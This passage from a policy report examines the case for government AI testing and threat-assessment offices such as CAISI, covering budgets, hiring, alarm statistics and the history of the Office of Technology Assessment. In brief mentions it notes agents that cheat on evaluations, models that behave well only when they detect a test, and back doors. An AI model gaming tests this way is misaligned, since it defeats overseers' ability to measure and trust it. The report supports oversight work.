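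Exercises can expose weaknesses and still lead to little change. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic, and found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and that supplies would run short. Covid-19 arrived within months, before the government had fixed most of these problems. An exercise on AI should end by assigning each weakness to a named official, with a deadline for fixing it, and the office should check the fixes at the next exercise.

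AI tools can take over some of the reading, forecasting and checking. METR already uses language models to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and several people then review those runs. Forecasting programs have improved quickly, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by mid-2026. But the human scores date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment.

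Other evidence on AI forecasting is less favourable. In tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, professionals still beat the bots in spring 2026, according to *FutureEval spring results*. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that many claims that AI matches human forecasters rest on questions whose answers were already known and may have leaked to the models. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An office can copy the price where a betting market exists, so AI forecasts are more useful for narrow questions that nobody bets on, such as how soon a free model will pass a given cyber test.

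AI tools are worse at deciding what to measure. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. An office could let AI sort hundreds of papers and incident reports, but it would still need people to choose which threats to test for and write the tests.

### How often an alarm is right

An office also has to decide how much to trust a positive test. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the models an office tests have some dangerous capability, and that the test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

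Of 1,000 such models, 50 have the capability and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of 135 alarms, only 40 are right, or about 30%. In general, with prior probability p, detection rate s and false-alarm rate f, the chance that an alarm is right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Most alarms here are false because the capability is rare, even though the test is fairly good. A negative result is more informative, since 10 of the 865 models that pass, or about 1%, have the capability.

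If the office gives every flagged model a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, the second test will flag on average 32 of the 40 real cases and 9.5 of the 95 false ones. A model flagged by both tests therefore has a 77% chance of being a real case. If the second test is negative, the chance falls to about 9%, which is still above the original 5%.

But an office that acts only on two alarms misses 18 of the 50 dangerous models, compared with 10 if it acts on one. A sensible approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, the office could run another test and privately tell the developer. It could wait for a second alarm before asking ministers to restrict a release, unless the harm would be so great that even a 30% chance that the model is dangerous justifies acting.

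It is difficult to make two tests independent. If both use the same software or similar tasks, they may share a fault. Suppose half of the false alarms recur in the second test instead of one in ten. When both tests raise an alarm, they are then right only 40% of the time. A better second test would use a different method. For example, if the first test is a benchmark of the model alone, the second could measure what people can do with the model. Even then, a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass both.

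### What $10 million, $26 million and $84 million buy

IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. At that rate, CAISI's regular $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing.

IFP's method adds 10% for overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and 8% for computing. This raises the cost per person to about $454,000. The table applies these ratios to three budgets.

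| Annual budget | Staff | Computing | What the office leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | $0.7 million | Many requests from other agencies, and regular tests of most new models |
| $26 million ("limited") | 57 | $1.8 million | Research with the defence agency DARPA, AI hackathons, standards for AI incident response, protection of developers' secrets |
| $84 million ("equipped") | 185 | $5.7 million | Most general capability tests, which IFP leaves to industry, and much of the research on hidden back doors |

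The first row is close to the current situation, as AFPI puts CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30. IFP's limited centre would test new American and foreign models for the main risks and do basic research on foreign AI, but it would have little capacity to tell the intelligence agencies what to look for. The equipped centre would regularly give the agencies that guidance and would test more models more often, though it would still develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other departments.

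IFP's figures are rough. IFP uses one salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The computing budget may also be too small, since AISI found that models solve harder tasks when testers allow more computation. AFPI requests a similar range for CAISI, $50–100 million a year.

### Hiring when companies pay more

The law limits federal pay, so a larger budget alone does not solve the hiring problem. The ordinary federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. An agency can add a bonus of 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the government's personnel office, but total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. AFPI says that median pay for software engineers at AI companies is over $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell shares in their former employer. "Critical position pay" can exceed the limit for a few posts, and IFP notes that NIST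 has special authority to pay senior scientists more.

Secondments avoid part of the problem. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres and share the cost with them. The act does not cover AI companies, but the Defense Department has a separate exchange programme that does, and AFPI wants to extend it to civilian agencies. People on secondment bring recent knowledge but leave after a year or two, so permanent staff should maintain the tests and records.

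The Tech Force, which the personnel office launched in December 2025, offers about 1,000 technologists one- to two-year posts, with salaries paid by the agencies. It received 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. AFPI also proposes a reserve of experts who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. A reservist could help greatly in the two weeks after an alarming test. But an engineer from one AI company should not test a rival's model or see its secrets, so the office would need reservists from several employers or from outside the AI companies.

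Some work is cheaper to contract out than to do in-house. For example, an office that needs a biological experiment once a year should pay a laboratory that already has the equipment and safety staff. The office still needs at least one biologist of its own to specify the experiment and recognise a bad result.

### A quarter's work for twelve people

Under IFP's ratios, a 12-person office would cost about $5.5 million a year, including $370,000 for computing and $460,000 for outside work. It could employ four test engineers, two trend analysts, three threat analysts (for cyber, biology and intelligence), an exercise organiser who also edits reports, an operations manager and a director.

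A twelve-person office has 156 person-weeks in a quarter. Leave and training take about 24 of them. The plan below is one way to divide the remaining 132.

| Weeks | Work | Person-weeks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Update trends and indicators | 14 | A list of thresholds crossed, with two growth rates for each trend |
| 2–9 | Test three models, then retest any that raise an alarm | 40 | Scores, checked records and confirmed alarms |
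| 3–8 | Revise one cyber and one biological threat model | 22 | Missing abilities that the next tests should measure |
| 5–8 | Run a panel of about 18 forecasters | 8 | Median forecasts and the main reasons for disagreement |
| 7–10 | Prepare and hold one half-day exercise | 8 | Weaknesses, each with an owner and a deadline |
| 10–13 | Write the report, brief officials and score old forecasts | 12 | Up to ten judgements, each with a probability and a date |
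| All | Management, security and contracts | 12 | Access to models and outside laboratories |
| All | Reserve for surprises | 16 | Answers to urgent questions |

The director should protect the reserve. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, intends to update its forecasts regularly, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* came out late because the staff were finishing other publications. A minister's urgent request would delay a government office's forecasts in the same way. If a major model appears in week 6, the office should use the reserve first, then postpone the exercise. It should still score its old forecasts to find out which of its methods work.

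Developers release far more than three models a quarter, so the trend analysts would have to choose which three the office tests. They would probably choose the strongest closed model, the strongest free one, and one that stood out on an indicator. The office would rely on other testers' results for the rest.

It would also drop technical standards, international negotiations, advice to agencies on buying AI, and research on fraud and persuasion. It could not receive incident reports from the whole country, which the clearinghouse proposal assumed would take 15 staff. It would also not forecast when AI will surpass people at everything. The 2026 expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for roughly that, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. That range is too wide to help an official decide what to do next quarter.

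## The case for and against creating such agencies

The case for an AI standards centre or a threat-assessment office has five premises:

- Governments need technical knowledge of AI.
- Companies and markets will not supply it reliably.
- Existing agencies do not have it.
- A few scarce experts achieve more in one team than spread across the government.
- What they find will change decisions.

The case for such an agency depends on three assumptions, and a government that doubts any of them should probably spend its money differently. If companies reliably published what officials need, officials could read it without an agency's help. If experts worked better apart, each department should hire its own. If the agency's findings changed nothing, the money would do more good in better defences.

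Supporters come from both parties. When the commerce secretary renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* credited its survival to lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. MeriTalk reported that Republican Jay Obernolte's plan to write CAISI into law builds on the work of a bipartisan task force he co-led.

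But these supporters want different things. The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to help American companies win the AI race. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wants it to define the best safety practices and identify the models that meet them. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues for a permanent institute because of the threats from biological weapons, disinformation and cyber attacks. All agree that the centre should exist, but they might well disagree about what it should do when a leading American model fails a test.

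### Does a government need its own experts?

Even a government that never regulates AI has to buy it, defend its networks against it and respond when something goes wrong. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation, accepts this and hopes a team of government experts would lead to "carefully considered regulatory proposals". It calls such expertise a logical step now that the government tests models.

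CNAS also argues that protections take time to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of harm may not have them when it needs them. It adds that a serious accident could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. However, the United States already had an expert nuclear regulator when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, which weakens the comparison as support for CNAS's case.

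Some critics distrust the experts. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) complained that Paul Christiano, one of the US institute's leading staff members, put the chance of an AI takeover that kills most people at 10–20%. People who are very worried about AI may well be more likely to apply for such jobs. That could bias a forecast, which depends on judgement, but it matters less for a test score that outsiders can reproduce. The case for testing also doesn't depend on Christiano's estimate. Brookings called the risk of human extinction "speculative and distracting" and still wanted a permanent institute.

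A more common worry is mission creep, in which a body that starts by measuring ends up regulating. There are signs of this. Cato describes NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks as a significant "soft law" tool. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, sees the voluntary reviews under the June 2026 executive order as an important shift in the direction of AI regulation. The Institute for Law & AI calls the role that the Great American AI Act would give CAISI "quasi-regulatory", because the centre would oversee private auditors.

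Several free-market writers support CAISI only if testing stays voluntary. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner presents CAISI's agreements with developers as an alternative to licensing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that officials who could hold back a model would demand political concessions in return. Officials might, for example, ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

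These critics are probably right that testing makes regulation easier. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to force two Anthropic models off the market. Without CAISI, the department would have had the same powers but fewer people who could judge how dangerous the models were.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for Cato, Londoño (2026) calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than formal licensing, because companies had no public criteria to meet and no way to appeal. Londoño proposes a statute that limits what officials may do and ties their decisions to specific risks. Somebody would still have to measure those risks, so mission creep is a better reason to limit a testing body's powers by law than to have no testing body.

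### Will companies supply the knowledge?

One argument against creating such agencies is that companies already provide many of the warnings about AI-enabled threats. The most important warning of 2026 came when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which no law required it to do. A government testing body might not have given that warning any sooner.

Companies, however, decide what to disclose and can change their minds. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. Officials without their own testers could do little more than ask the companies about their self-policing.

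A government tester that relies on voluntary access has a reason to be gentle, because a company it embarrasses may stop cooperating. National Review cited big technology companies' lobbying to write the US institute into law as evidence of such capture. That evidence is weak, because the companies might have lobbied for the institute because they prefer one federal tester to fifty sets of state rules.

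A better test of capture is whether the body publishes unwelcome findings about companies that give it access. AISI has done so in its reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. CAISI's critical reports have been about Chinese models, and it doesn't need cooperation from their developers. The House bill to codify CAISI could make capture more likely, because CAISI would need developers' consent to publish what they provide.

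Voluntary tests can also make people feel safer than they are. In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would keep its updated testing framework secret, including the criteria and the names of the companies invited to take part. Londoño (2026) objects in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that outsiders then have to take the government's and the companies' word for the results, and cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer had connections in the White House.

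Publishing the results would solve only part of the problem, because developers choose whether to take part. If a test catches 80% of the dangerous models submitted, but developers submit only half of the dangerous models that exist, the government catches only 40% of them (0.5 × 0.8). The public might see a long list of models that passed and believe that the government catches 80%. A testing body can reduce this risk by also listing the major models it has not tested.

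Check My Ads, a watchdog group, makes a different complaint about the Great American AI Act, arguing in a letter to the Senate majority leader that the draft "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe". This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents audits and reports as sufficient protection, but a weaker argument against having testers, because a government that wanted to ban unsafe products would need a way to identify them.

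Such agencies may also give large companies an advantage over small ones. Large companies can spare engineers to work with government testers, and a record of official testing may help them win contracts. If a law required audits costing $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% at one with $50 billion.

The Great American AI Act partly deals with this by applying its reporting duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers still object to its auditing and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Liccardo wants companies to compete on safety, and his bill would give those that meet CAISI's standards an advantage over less safe rivals. If proving that a model meets the standards is expensive, however, the bill could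 favour large companies rather than safe ones.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

A new body may duplicate the work of existing ones. In the United States, for example, the NSA already has experts on cyber attacks, and the Energy Department's laboratories have experts on nuclear weapons. Other parts of the government have much less expertise. AFPI reports that the government's AI course for procurement staff had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, although the Pentagon alone employs 186,000 such staff.

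Congress once closed an expert office, the Office of Technology Assessment, largely on the grounds that others could do its work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Congress created the office in October 1972 to get early indications of the good and bad effects of new technology. Members were tired of relying on the executive branch's experts to judge the executive branch's own proposals. Representative Chuck Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

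The office was much bigger than CAISI is now. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 prices), more than three times CAISI's regular allocation. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 from 1985, but the office also hired many contractors. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, or roughly 34 a year. It could not run laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on other people's measurements.

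The founders of the Office of Technology Assessment tried to protect it from party politics. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, so neither party had a majority. The board appointed a director for up to six years, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. Executive agencies had to give the office information on request, whereas CAISI cannot require anyone to do so. The office studied a subject when a committee chair or the board asked, or when the director proposed it in consultation with the board. It set out options but did not recommend one.

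After the Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they stopped the office's funding as part of their effort to make the government smaller. Their main stated reason was that the office duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, admitted that the office had "done a good job" but said that the research service and GAO, Congress's auditor, could do the same work.

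Critics had also complained for years that the office was slow and biased. A report could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Supporters replied that the office also briefed committees, testified and wrote shorter papers while long studies were under way.

The accusation of bias centred on a study of President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality control in general but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by the office's director commended it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile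 defence. Both sides relied on reviewers who may have been biased, so the reviews did little to settle the argument. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, later said the office had simply recognised that the technology would not work as claimed and reported it.

The evenly split board did not convince Republicans that the office was neutral. According to one scholar the research service cites, they were bound to suspect bias because Democrats had dominated Congress throughout the office's existence.

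Packard's claim about duplication can be checked against what happened after Congress closed the office. Congress did not transfer the office's budget and staff to another agency. It used the National Academies more for a short time, then returned to its earlier level. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. Many of the 750 were short papers, which makes the comparison unfair, but the drop was still large. In 2019 GAO created a special office for this work, with 49 analysts and plans for 140. Other agencies could therefore do the work, but they took more than two decades to build a comparable staff.

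Defenders of the office conclude that Congress needed it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* calls it the most obvious missing piece in Congress's expertise. Critics can answer that Congress has managed without the office and keeps declining to bring it back, although Congress may have declined to fund advice it needed. The House voted $6 million for the office in 2019, but the final law left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum, Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reports. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes lingering doubts, especially among conservatives, about the office's effectiveness and political baggage.

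The office still exists in law because Congress never repealed the statute that created it, but it has no board, director or staff. Bills to codify CAISI would likewise protect it only as long as Congress also funded it.

The complaint that AI bodies are too slow applies to some of their work more than the rest. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did, but a general study of AI and jobs that took 18 months would describe models that few people still used.

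An AI body in the executive branch also doesn't solve the problem that led Congress to create its own office. Members still had to ask the administration why CAISI's reports had stopped. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would help by making GAO's technology office permanent and expanding its horizon scanning. In July the commission was still looking for congressional sponsors for the bill.

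### One team or many?

If the government divided CAISI's 20 to 30 staff among ten departments, each would get two or three people, too few to build and maintain a set of difficult tests. AFPI calls CAISI the government's densest concentration of AI talent and wants it to work as a "strike team" that helps whichever agency needs it.

Small teams inside large departments are also hard to staff. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned an office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. GAO found that the office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). An engineer who joins CAISI at least has colleagues in the same field.

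However, if all the experts work in one office, a single order can silence them. When the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, the government had no other civilian team to do the work. A single team is best for testing frontier models, because the work takes many specialists and is much the same whichever department needs the results. It is a worse choice for checking how a particular agency uses the models, because it may know little about how AI is used in a hospital or a tax office.

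### Will the findings change decisions?

This is the least certain of the five premises. Burnham's speech after AISI's warning is a good example of influence, though he might have acted anyway. CAISI had little influence on the decision to withdraw Anthropic's models. The Office of Technology Assessment faced the same doubt in 1979, when Democratic senator Jim Sasser told its leaders that colleagues thought most of its studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse.

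The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment shows what a very small office can do. President Nixon created it in 1973 to compare American military power with that of other countries and look 20 to 30 years ahead. According to CNAS (2025), it had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. CNAS credits it with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades. Its director advised the defence secretary directly, and Andrew Marshall was director for more than 40 years, so the office could pursue unpopular ideas for a long time. However, it depended heavily on the secretary's goodwill.

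In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment's staff to move to other jobs and cancelled its contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match its priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). Hegseth restored it in October 2025 with a smaller budget and a lower rank. In August 2026 the OSD Historical Office's official list of senior Pentagon posts still had Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" (OSD Historical Office, 2026), probably because the director had lost rank, not because the office had closed again.

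The office's forecasts are hard to judge because much of its work was secret and its defenders cite the predictions that came true. A State Department bureau that sent secret AI forecasts to one official would have the same weakness, since nobody outside could check its record. A new secretary could also close the bureau before its long-range forecasts could be tested.

Politicians of both parties worry about who controls such offices, usually when the other party is in power. Some critics fear the Trump White House's influence on CAISI. AFPI fears that a later administration will make the centre work on diversity and discrimination, and it wants Congress to prohibit this.

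A law alone may not keep an office's findings public. Congress created the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by statute in the 1980s, but in 2026 the Pentagon cut the office and ended its public reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The department said this would save money, while critics expected expensive mistakes. A board like the Office of Technology Assessment's would offer somewhat better protection. If removing CAISI's director had required seven votes on an evenly split board, the White House could not have done it in four days without some support from the other party.

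Even an office that rarely changes a decision may be worth its cost. Suppose it costs $10 million a year and has a 5% chance each year of improving a major decision. It pays for itself if the improvement is worth at least $200 million, or $1 billion if the chance is only 1%. Stopping an outbreak or a long power grid failure could easily be worth that much, but a slightly better-written advisory would not be.

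The same money could instead pay for defences. AISI costs about as much per year, on average, as the first phase of Britain's Cyber Shield. NCSC's confidence in basic security measures supports this option. If AISI measures the next model more precisely, a hospital that doesn't install updates will be no safer.

Defences are probably a better investment than testing where officials already know what to do and the obstacle is money or effort, as with updating old hospital computers. Testing is more valuable where they do not know which defence they will need or how soon. For example, if tests showed that novices can follow a model's laboratory advice, that would be a reason to spend more on screening DNA orders before buying other protections. A government with very little money should start with the computer updates.

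### Alternatives to a dedicated body

Three other arrangements could do some of the same work.

| Alternative | Better than a dedicated body when |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with public accreditation | Good tests already exist, many companies need them, and the testers don't need secret intelligence |
| Experts inside each agency | The main question is how AI performs in one setting, and the agency can fill the posts |
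| Liability and insurance | Harms are frequent, victims can prove who caused them, and the company can afford to pay |

**Independent evaluators.** AI companies test their own models or choose who tests them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that auditors could no longer win work by being lenient. Companies would join voluntarily and pay fees to fund the system. A company that disliked its auditor could presumably leave unless a law or a large customer required the audit.

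The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should rely more on outside auditors. Cato also sees these auditors as protection against a government that uses unfounded safety claims to block a company it dislikes, although it worries that the licensing process could be captured. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and officials could pressure it through accreditation. It would also need staff who can recognise a bad audit. Accredited auditors could therefore take over a standards centre's routine tests, but the government would still need some of its own experts.

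AFPI supports placing AI experts inside each agency as well as enlarging CAISI. The federal Tech Force is meant to place teams of about 30 to 40 people in most large agencies, each team as big as CAISI is now. AFPI also suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and recruitment rules. Ten agencies could then hire up to 200 people, compared with 185 in IFP's plan for a well-equipped CAISI.

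An AI expert at a health agency would be better placed than CAISI to notice if doctors trusted an AI tool too much, because the expert could watch them use it. But most of the AI experts agencies recruit would help them adopt AI rather than look for such problems, and Tech Force members leave after a year or two. If every agency wrote its own tests of frontier models, developers would have to answer the same questions many times.

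Companies that are liable for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it without an official telling them how. This can work well for ordinary harms, such as a faulty AI agent deleting customers' records, because victims know what they lost and insurers can use past claims to set premiums and charge careless companies more.

Liability law works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets causes $500 billion in damage. It can pay at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the accident. Insurers have no record of such losses to use in setting premiums. A victim may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used.

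Liability may even require a standards centre. Liccardo's bill would have CAISI define best practice for each category of risk, and would protect companies whose models met it from liability under state law for that risk. This would give courts and companies a clearer rule. But if CAISI's definition fell behind the technology, a company could avoid liability by meeting an outdated standard, and victims would lose their claim under state law. CAISI produces guidance slowly, so the protection would need to expire quickly unless CAISI renewed it.

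Foreign open-weight models are a problem for all three alternatives. Moonshot AI did not need an American auditor's approval to publish Kimi K3, and an American hospital attacked with the model would have little chance of recovering its losses from the company in court. An agency with its own experts could test the model, but its staff would need to have the tests ready in the days before the weights came out.
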